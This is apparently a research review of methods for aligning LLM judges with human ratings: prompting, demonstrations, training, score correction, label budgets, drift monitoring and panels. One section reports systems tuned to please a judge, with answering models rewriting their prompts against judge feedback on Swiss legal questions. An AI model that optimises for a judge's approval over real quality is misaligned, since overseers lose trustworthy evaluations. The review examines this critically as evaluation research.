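Adding training to demonstrations did not raise Sarvam-M's score on this measure. The two combined methods reached 0.177 and 0.184, and the untrained model reached 0.184 with demonstrations alone. The combined methods scored above the means (0.132 at most), but the researchers tried them only on Sarvam-M. Training's one advantage was that the combined methods improved all four rubrics, while demonstrations alone left completeness about the same.

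The other models don't follow the same pattern. Demonstrations and fine-tuning worked equally well for Gemma, but Aya gained almost nothing from demonstrations and went from 0.011 to 0.107 with training. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.5, averaged 0.131 without adaptation, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of method.

Fine-tuning and preference optimisation also did some harm that the means don't show. They lowered the correlation on completeness from 0.134 to 0.079 and widened the spread of accuracy scores to about 2.2 times that of the human scores.

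To test whether rescaling would work as well as demonstrations, the researchers shifted and stretched the trained judges' scores to fit up to 160 human-rated answers. Sarvam-M rose from 0.136 to 0.144, well below the 0.184 it reached with demonstrations, and Gemma fell from 0.154 to 0.150. This was predictable, because rescaling can only change how scores on the four rubrics compare with one another when pooled. But the comparison rules out the idea that the demonstrations merely taught the judge to use the scale.

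All these correlations are very low. Even 0.184 is less than half the lowest figure in the 13 healthcare studies. One possible reason is the human scores, which came from 15 annotators. The dataset merges their ratings without recording who gave which, so nobody can calculate how well the annotators agreed or how high a good judge could have scored. With only three models, no difference between methods could reach statistical significance in a test across models. The results are a reason to try demonstrations before training, but they are too weak to rank the methods in general.

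### How much of the change pointed towards people

Training raised the spread of the judges' scores from 0.32 to 1.08 times the human spread, while the correlation rose only from 0.081 to 0.132. To see what had changed, the researchers split the change in each judge's scores into three parts. The invented example below does this for four answers with scores out of 100.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Sum of squares | Share |
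|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 70 | 40 | 60 | 30 | | |
| Judge before training | 54 | 54 | 46 | 46 | | |
| Judge after training | 72 | 48 | 32 | 48 | | |
| Change | +18 | −6 | −14 | +2 | 560 | 100% |
| Part 1: stretch | +6 | +6 | −6 | −6 | 144 | 26% |
| Part 2: towards people | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | 16 | 3% |
| Part 3: everything else | +10 | −10 | −10 | +10 | 400 | 71% |

Before training, the judge prefers Answers 1 and 2 to Answers 3 and 4. The part of the change that stretches its scores strengthens that preference without changing the order. The part that moves its scores towards human scores adds preferences that people have and the judge lacked, for Answer 1 over Answer 2 and for Answer 3 over Answer 4. The remaining part follows neither pattern. Together, the three parts raise the spread of the judge's scores from 25% to 90% of the human spread, but raise their correlation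 with human scores only from 0.32 to 0.35.

The real judges changed in much the same way. Movement towards human judgments made up at most 3.5% of the change for every model and method. Stretching the judge's existing scores made up 17% to 30% for Sarvam-M and Gemma and almost nothing for Aya. The remaining 67% to 99% was neither. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training mostly amplified the ranking a judge already had and reshuffled the rest.

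The 3.5% makes the effect look smaller than it is, because the shares use squared distances. In the example, the 3% share comes from moves of two points, while the unrelated part comes from moves of ten. If the judge had made only the stretch and the two-point moves, its correlation would have risen to 0.50, but the unrelated changes cancelled most of that gain.

Low correlations also make a large share almost impossible. A judge with a correlation of 0.184 has only 3.4% of its variance in common with the human scores (0.184 squared), so even a big relative improvement will look tiny on this measure. Demonstrations helped Sarvam-M far more than fine-tuning plus preference optimisation did, yet their average share was only 1.1%, compared with 2.8%. The decomposition explains where the extra spread came from, but the correlations are a better guide for choosing between methods.

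### Direct comparisons on the same items

Training did much better in a second comparison. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) tested prompting, score correction and training on 11 sets of human ratings. The ratings cover the quality of summaries, chatbot replies and answers to instructions, and people's preferences between pieces of code. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with the mean human rating.

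| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched judge | 0.449 | 0.342 |
| G-Eval prompt with evaluation steps | 0.468 | 0.448 |
| Score correction from several rubric scores | 0.468 | 0.413 |
| Correction inside the model | 0.579 | 0.502 |
| Training with LoRA | 0.630 | 0.634 |

Unlike a simple mapping, the score correction here can reorder items, because a regression predicts the human rating from the judge's overall score and its scores on seven qualities. However, it rarely improved the order much for Qwen. Training improved it by a wide margin. The largest gain was on preferences between pieces of code, where Qwen's correlation rose from 0.168 to 0.632.

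Lyu and colleagues warn that score correction used at most 1,500 labels, while training used all that were available, up to about 14,000. But nine of the 11 sets had fewer than 1,500 training items, so score correction could use them all. On these nine, Qwen averaged 0.50 without adaptation, 0.50 with score correction and 0.64 with training, so extra labels can't explain most of training's advantage.

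This is good evidence that training can change a judge's ranking, at least for small models. It doesn't show that prompting can't, because the prompts were ready-made and the researchers didn't try demonstrations, the raters' guidelines or an automatic prompt search such as GEPA. A stronger judge might also gain less from training.

The method in the fourth row of the table helps to explain what training does. It adds a small learned correction to the model's internal state at one layer without changing the weights, so it isn't available to users with black-box access. It achieved most of the gain from training for Qwen and over half for Llama. One explanation is that the models already represented much of what people cared about but didn't use it in their scores. The probes that Haldar's team trained on judges' internal states support this explanation. Janusko and colleagues say their results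 can't show whether soft prompts add information or reorganise what the model already has. Some of their gains on FairBotBench came from repairing collapsed or inverted scales.

Training achieved much more here than in the Microsoft study. The unadapted judges also started from higher correlations, 0.34 to 0.45 compared with 0.08, which suggests that the human ratings were more consistent or the task more familiar. Either would make it easier to learn from examples. The Microsoft result may therefore apply only to hard, subjective tasks with noisy labels.

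### Prompts that changed the ranking

Prompting can also change how a judge ranks items. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared prompting strategies on three datasets with human scores. The strategies' average Spearman correlations with those scores ranged from 0.321 to 0.483, and giving the judge a role to play did best. Some of the prompts may have made the judges worse, so the range may exaggerate how much a user could gain. The same strategy also worked much better for some judges than for others. On translations, one strategy gave a correlation of 0.455 when Gemma was the judge and 0.219 when Aya was.

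*HypoEval* (2025) reports an improvement over G-Eval, an established prompt. It uses a small set of human ratings to generate hypotheses about what makes a text good, and the judge then scores each text against those hypotheses. On ten of the study's 18 aspects of quality, the average Spearman correlation for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.53, compared with 0.47 for G-Eval. A fine-tuned model averaged only 0.34 on the same ten aspects, the opposite of what Lyu's team found.

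The size of the judge may explain the conflict. When Lyu and colleagues tried the same approach with Qwen 2.5 7B, it averaged 0.455 on the ten sets where it applied, compared with 0.477 for the unadapted judge. A small model may be unable to apply a good hypothesis even when it is in the prompt. However, Lyu and colleagues had to leave out parts of the original method on most of the sets, so this wasn't an exact replication.

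Many reports of successful prompt tuning don't show whether the judge's ranking changed, because they measure agreement on yes-or-no verdicts. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), about 50 revisions of a prompt raised kappa from 0.37 to 0.55 on decisions to accept or reject an item. The judge might have become better at telling good items from bad, or it might have become stricter or more lenient, which a mapping could have achieved if the judge had given scores. The researchers did read its reasoning and rejected revisions that led to the right verdict for the wrong reason. They also found that kappa could vary by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt, so small gains in such studies may be due to chance.

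### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use a strong current judge and items each rated by at least three people on several verifiable and several subjective rubrics. Researchers would adapt the judge by score mapping, a tuned prompt that includes the raters' guidelines, demonstrations and training, using the same labels for each method. They would then compare its rank correlation on new items with that of a held-out rater. Neither main study does all of this. Lyu's team used small judges and fairly basic prompts, and the health ratings in the Microsoft study lack rater identities.

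If the unadapted judge ordered the items as well as the held-out rater did, its remaining errors would be in scale, and mapping its scores to the human scale would be enough. If a better prompt closed a gap in ranking, the judge had lacked information that people could write down. If only training closed it, the labels contained information that the prompt had failed to convey. If nothing worked, researchers could collect more ratings per item and average them. This would raise the judge's correlation with the human ratings if noise in the labels had made a good ranking look poor, but would make little difference if the judge ranked items by different criteria than the raters.

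The answer may well differ between rubrics, so a user with several should check each one. The check requires only the judge's existing scores and a sample of items with more than one human rating. A judge that falls well short of a held-out rater on rank correlation needs a better prompt, demonstrations or training.

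## How many human labels are needed and how long the result lasts

Every remedy so far needs human labels, and how many depends on what they are for. A few dozen may be enough to find gaps in a prompt. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a guide for programmers, suggests collecting 10 acceptable outputs and 20 unacceptable ones, some only subtly wrong. A companion page, *Build an expert judge*, recommends 30 labels from a domain expert over 300 from non-experts.

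However, 30 labels are too few to show how good the judge is. If it catches 18 of the 20 unacceptable outputs, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Estimating an average precisely takes many more labels, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a framework for calculating how many are needed when a judge's ratings supplement human ones. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels. In the earlier example, a margin of ±5.1 points took 200 labels, so ±2.5 would take about 800.

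Training usually needs the most, from fewer than 1,500 labels for most of Lyu's datasets to the 9,615 rated replies that Janusko's team used.

### Linear and flexible corrections

A score mapping can work with far fewer labels if its shape is simple. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (May 2026) compares a straight line with a flexible curve. The line predicts the human score from the judge's score $j$:

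$$\hat{y} = \alpha + \beta j$$

This Bayesian version starts from a mild assumption that the judge is about right ($\alpha$ near 0 and $\beta$ near 1) and revises it as labels come in. It also gives a range for each corrected score. The alternative is a neural flow, a small neural network that moves each score in tiny steps to the predicted human score. A flow can learn almost any smooth curve.

The test used 1,700 answers, including 200 kept for measuring the results. It used GPT-4's scores in place of human ones, and simulated the judge with a formula that made those scores stricter, narrowed their range, and added noise and an S-shaped bend.

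| Correction | Labels | Mean absolute error | Pearson correlation | Distance from the reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural flow | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Neural flow | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

The linear correction gained nothing from 1,400 extra labels. Once the best line is fitted, the remaining error comes from noise and from the bend, which a straight line cannot fit. The flow can fit the bend, but it has thousands of parameters to estimate. Its shape near a score of 1 depends mostly on the labels near 1, whereas every label helps to estimate the slope of a line. A sample of 100 might contain only three labels near 1, so the flow may fit the peculiarities of those three answers.

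The paper recommends the linear correction for 50 to 100 labels and the flow for about 1,000 or more. The evidence for choosing the linear correction with so few labels is thin. With 100 labels, the flow already had the lower average error, and the linear correction was better only at matching the distribution of scores. That result comes from a single random draw of the data. Over 50 draws with 100 labels, the linear correction's distance from the reference distribution averaged 0.060, about twice the figure in the table. The paper didn't repeat the test over multiple draws for the flow, so we don't know which method would do better on average.

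A better reason to start with a line is that the flow is only slightly more accurate. With 1,500 labels, it reduced the error by another 0.04 points, on a simulated judge designed to have a bend that a line can't fit. Real judges may bend less. Using real judges and human scores, Subasic's team found almost no benefit beyond 200 labels.

### Choosing which items to label

A small sample is more useful if it represents the whole collection well. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (September 2026) tested this on CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers who afterwards answered questions about how well they had gone. The researchers drew 1,000 candidate samples of conversations at random. For each sample, they fitted corrections for several judges and measured how closely the corrected scores matched the distribution of human scores. They kept the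 best sample and tested it on a judge that they hadn't used to choose it.

The table shows the average earth mover's distance between corrected and human scores. Without correction it was about 0.70.

| Correction | Choice of items | 8 items | 32 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to minimise the distance | Random | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Line fitted to minimise the distance | Optimised | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
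| Matching the mean and spread | Random | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Matching the mean and spread | Optimised | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Eight random conversations may easily include too many good ones or no bad ones, so choosing them carefully helps a lot. A random set of 128 usually resembles the whole collection, so the advantage disappears. The paper uses a fixed set of 32 and recommends matching the mean and spread, although with that method the optimised set was only slightly better than a random one (0.48 against 0.51).

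This procedure doesn't reduce the number of labels a new task needs. The search compared its candidates with human scores for the rest of the collection, so people had to rate more than 1,600 conversations first. The procedure saves work later, when someone wants to use a new judge on similar material, because they need to run that judge on only 32 conversations that already have human scores.

The researchers also applied the corrections to 200 phone-style conversations about flight bookings, most of them with an AI agent. The recommended method reduced the average distance between judges' overall scores from 1.44 to 0.29. But the corrections can't change any judge's ranking, so they didn't make the judges any better at picking the more successful call. Most judges did no better at this than a rule that always picks the shorter call. That rule agreed with people 65% of the time, while people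 agreed with one another 84% of the time.

### Labels for a panel of judges

Deciding how to combine the verdicts of a panel of judges requires human labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares two methods, using seven judges. One gives each judge a weight or averages the verdicts. The other builds a table with a row for every combination of verdicts and records what people said for each. The table can capture patterns that weights miss, such as a judge that is reliable only when another disagrees with it. But if each of the seven judges can answer "A", "B" or "tie", there are 2,187 possible combinations, and a few hundred labels will leave most rows empty.

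Simple weighting had a lower error than the table in 16 of 20 comparisons, which used between 20 and 800 labels for fitting, and 11 of those differences were statistically clear. The table had the lower error in an artificial test where the right answer depended on a combination of six verdicts, but it needed hundreds of labels to fill its rows.

More labels helped on some datasets but hardly at all on others. On LLMBar, the squared error of simple weighting fell from 0.229 with 20 labels to 0.186 with 300. On votes from Chatbot Arena's successor, it fell only from 0.238 with 50 labels to 0.232 with 400. Always predicting a 50% chance would give an error of 0.25. The judges' verdicts seem to contain little information about those votes, and more labels can't add that information.

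These budgets don't include the other 200 to 600 labels per dataset that Zhu and colleagues used to order the judges and choose between the fitted panels. For a team with a fixed total, they suggest a 1:2:1 split. With 200 labels, the team would use 50 to order the judges, 100 to fit the weights and 50 to choose the final panel.

*DIAL* (2026), which uses human comparisons to correct the consensus of a panel of judges, reports good results from small samples. In one set of tests, it used 300 comparisons for Chatbot Arena, 80 for MT-Bench and 60 for PandaLM. The full panel had 21 judges, but six models with downloadable weights were enough to reduce the number of human labels needed.

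### Judge drift and PromptOps

All these figures assume that the labelled sample resembles the items the judge will evaluate later. Judge drift occurs when an unchanged judge agrees less with human raters as the material changes. For example, a shop's chatbot might start to receive complaints instead of product questions, and a judge prompt tuned on product questions might work poorly on the complaints.

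In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated prompt tuning can keep a judge aligned with human ratings as new replies arrive. They used FairBotBench, the collection of shop conversations from the soft-prompt study. The judge scored 500 chatbot replies one at a time, and after each one the system received the average of three human ratings. An optimiser could rewrite the prompt after replies 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only the ratings received so far.

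The researchers tried five optimisers, alone and in combination:

- GEPA and SIMBA, which revise prompts in response to errors.
- Rubric synthesis, in which a stronger model writes 12 new rubrics and the system keeps the best one, or the old one if none is better.
- Two methods that choose demonstrations. Simulated annealing changes one example at a time and sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. A tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) predicts from earlier trials which sets will work.

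The judges were GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4 26B, and both started with a G-Eval-style prompt. On streams without a shift, the best choice depended on the judge. With Gemma, a large SIMBA search used about 26 million tokens but did no better than a medium one that used 19 million.

For the main test, the researchers changed the mix of human scores abruptly after item 214, about halfway between two scheduled updates. They tested six set-ups per judge. The table shows how much tuning reduced the error compared with the unchanged starting prompt, on streams where low scores came first. Each figure is the median of three streams, and a negative figure means tuning made the judge worse.

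| Judge and optimiser | Before the shift (items 164–214) | Just after (215–265) | At the end (418–500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4 nano** | | | |
| Rubric synthesis, small | 54% | −8% | 32% |
| Rubric synthesis, medium | 58% | −12% | 25% |
| TPE, small | 11% | 5% | 11% |
| GEPA, small | 53% | 1% | 16% |
| GEPA, then TPE | 51% | 21% | 27% |
| SIMBA, then rubric synthesis | 58% | 7% | 34% |
| **Gemma 4 26B** | | | |
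| Rubric synthesis, small | 52% | 1% | 36% |
| Rubric synthesis, large | 59% | −11% | 39% |
| TPE, large | 40% | 40% | 32% |
| SIMBA, small | 57% | 43% | 43% |
| SIMBA, medium | 59% | 31% | 51% |
| SIMBA, then rubric synthesis | 51% | 23% | 39% |

Just after the shift, three of the tuned prompts did worse than the unchanged prompt. With GPT-5.4 nano, the small rubric search was still 4% worse after the next update. By the end, all 12 set-ups again did better than the unchanged prompt, though mostly by less than before the shift.

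The percentages imply that the unchanged prompt's error with GPT-5.4 nano fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 points after the shift, while the error of the small rubric search rose from 0.38 to 0.67. The tuned rubrics had probably learned which scores were common in the first part of the stream. Kleinkop and colleagues also suspect this kind of specialisation but say their experiment doesn't prove it.

Updating the prompt when errors rose, rather than on a schedule, reduced the damage. The most responsive version checked the last 20 ratings and rewrote the prompt if their average error was at least 0.4 points. It lowered the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 for medium rubric synthesis and from 0.59 to 0.49 for GEPA. The paper also gives 0.55 for GEPA on the ordinary schedule, which would make GEPA's gain smaller. Since average errors were above 0.4 even with this version, it must often have updated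 the prompt as soon as 20 new ratings arrived. The benefit may therefore come largely from updating more often, which costs more.

The experiment's main weakness is that feedback was immediate and complete. A company that had three people rate every reply would not need a judge. If it rated one reply in 50, it would need 1,000 replies to collect the 20 ratings that triggered an update in this experiment. Real ratings also arrive late and contradict one another. The study shows that prompt tuning can recover from a shift when ratings are plentiful, but it does not show how well tuning would work with the few ratings that most teams can afford.

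### Changes in the criteria and in the model

People may also change their minds about what they want, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls criteria drift. They need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out those criteria. Someone who starts out grading chatbot replies for politeness may decide after 50 of them that excessive apologies are worse than occasional bluntness.

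If raters change their standard, the early labels are out of date, and every method that uses them will reproduce the old standard. A prompt is the easiest to update, because someone can add a sentence straight away, for example about apologies. A score mapping or a trained judge needs new labels, or at least a review of the old ones.

The judge can also change if a vendor updates a hosted model without changing its name. A user can check for this by saving the judge's scores on a fixed set of items and having it rescore them periodically. If the scores move by more than they usually do between runs, the model or its settings have changed. If they stay the same while agreement with new human labels falls, the cause is more likely a change in the material or the raters.

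When a provider announces a replacement for the judge model, users need to run the same check and also compare the new model's judgments with human labels, because the same prompt can work much better with some models than with others.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* calls drift in the judge or the raters the primary failure in production. It suggests monitoring the slope $\beta$ of the linear correction and raising an alarm when there is more than a 5% probability that the slope is below 0.3. At that point the judge's scores are such a poor guide to the human ones that the team should examine the prompt instead of refitting the line. The team can only detect this if people keep supplying new labels.

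### Netflix's weekly human check

Netflix describes such monitoring in unusual detail in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Its judges check short messages that tell members why Netflix recommends a title. In its experiments, the company generated hundreds of thousands of these messages a week. It began with about 900 human-labelled messages and tuned three judges, one for each essential criterion.

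Each week during the tests, people rated a new sample of about 300 messages. It included messages that had passed at once, messages that had passed after revision and messages that the judges had rejected, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people rated each message, and the majority verdict counted as correct. On each measure of agreement $M$, the judge had to satisfy

$$M(\text{judge}) \ge \text{mean of the raters} - 2 \times \text{standard deviation of the raters}$$

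Suppose three raters catch 96%, 93% and 90% of the bad messages. Their mean is 93% and their standard deviation is 3 points, so the judge must catch at least 87%. In a harder week the raters might catch 95%, 85% and 75%, and the limit would drop to 65%.

The moving limit avoids penalizing the judge for items that people also find hard, but it can let a poor judge pass in a week when the raters disagree. A standard deviation based on three people is also a very rough estimate. However, the majority includes each rater's own vote, which makes the test stricter.

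The judges stayed within the limit on every measure throughout a five-week test with tens of millions of members. That is encouraging, but five weeks is short, and Netflix has never had to use its process for retuning a judge after an alert. Kong and colleagues warn that current agreement is a poor predictor of future agreement.

The people reading the messages found problems that the agreement figures did not show. Some messages compared two stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every essential criterion but were still confusing. When a problem recurred, Netflix's writers revised the guidelines and then retuned the judges. The guidelines serve as both the raters' instructions and the judges' starting rubrics.

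This maintenance used 1,500 labelled messages, in five weekly samples of 300, compared with the 900 Netflix started with. A team that wants to monitor its judge this closely will therefore need to budget for many more labels than the first sample requires.

### Systems tuned to please the judge

Drift can also happen because developers use the judge to improve the system it evaluates. Netflix does this on a small scale. When a judge rejects a message, the generator receives the judge's reason and can try again up to three times. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad messages and its errors are independent, at least one of four bad drafts will pass 34% of the time. It is therefore important that the weekly sample includes revised messages.

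Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied stronger pressure of this kind in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, using LEXam, a set of questions from Swiss law exams. They tuned the prompts of four models that answered the questions, without changing the judges. In each of six rounds, a model read the judge's comments on weak answers and rewrote its own instructions. The two judges were Qwen3-32B, which was lenient, and DeepSeek-V3, which was strict.

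The table shows how many points out of 100 each model gained on 2,541 new questions.

| Answering model | Tuned for lenient, scored by lenient | Tuned for lenient, scored by strict | Tuned for strict, scored by strict | Tuned for strict, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.7 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

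For three of the four models, even the strict judge preferred the answers tuned for the lenient one. This may be because the lenient judge's comments led to prompts with general advice on how to structure a legal analysis, while the strict judge's comments led to narrow prohibitions. One prohibition named particular articles of the criminal code and would be useless for most other questions.

The researchers recommend tuning with a lenient judge, but they tested only one lenient judge and one strict one. The two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, differ in many ways besides strictness, so another pair might give a different result.

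It is unclear whether the answers got better or only more pleasing to judges. Gains that carry over to a second judge probably don't come only from the first judge's quirks, but two judges can share a preference that people don't have. As the only human check, Elganayni and colleagues reviewed the ten questions with the largest gains themselves and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. All the improved answers they reviewed were also longer. Ten questions chosen for their large gains can't represent all 2,541, and they didn't have independent lawyers grade the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them.

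A team that tunes a system against a language-model judge should therefore have people rate the tuned system's outputs, and use a second model judge only for a preliminary check.

### The approaches compared

The label counts below are rough guides from the studies in this and earlier sections, and a hard or subjective task may need more.

| Approach | Access needed | Human labels | Cost of refitting | Known failure |
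|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt, by hand or automatically | Text only | About 30 to find gaps, 200 to 300 to tune and test | Hours of work or many model calls | Can specialise in old material and do worse than the original prompt after a shift |
| Adding demonstrations | Text only | A few to several dozen | Low, but prompts get longer | Helps some judges and tasks and harms others |
| Simple score mapping | Text only | About 50 to 200 per criterion | Almost none once labels exist | Leaves ranking errors in place and may hide rare labels |
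| Flexible score mapping | Text only | About 1,000 or more | Minutes on a laptop | Unreliable with few labels |
| Weighted panel of judges | Text only | About 100 to several hundred, including validation | Little computing, but several judge calls per item | Judges share mistakes |
| Training through a vendor | Vendor's tuning service | 100 to start, often thousands | A new paid job | The vendor can withdraw the service or the model |
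| Training with the weights, including soft prompts | Full weights | Hundreds to thousands | Processor time and technical skill | Often does worse on new questions and new models' answers |
| Human ratings supported by a judge | Text only | About 200 for a margin of ±5 points on an average | New human ratings for each system | Saves at most half the labels if the judge is no better than the model it evaluates |
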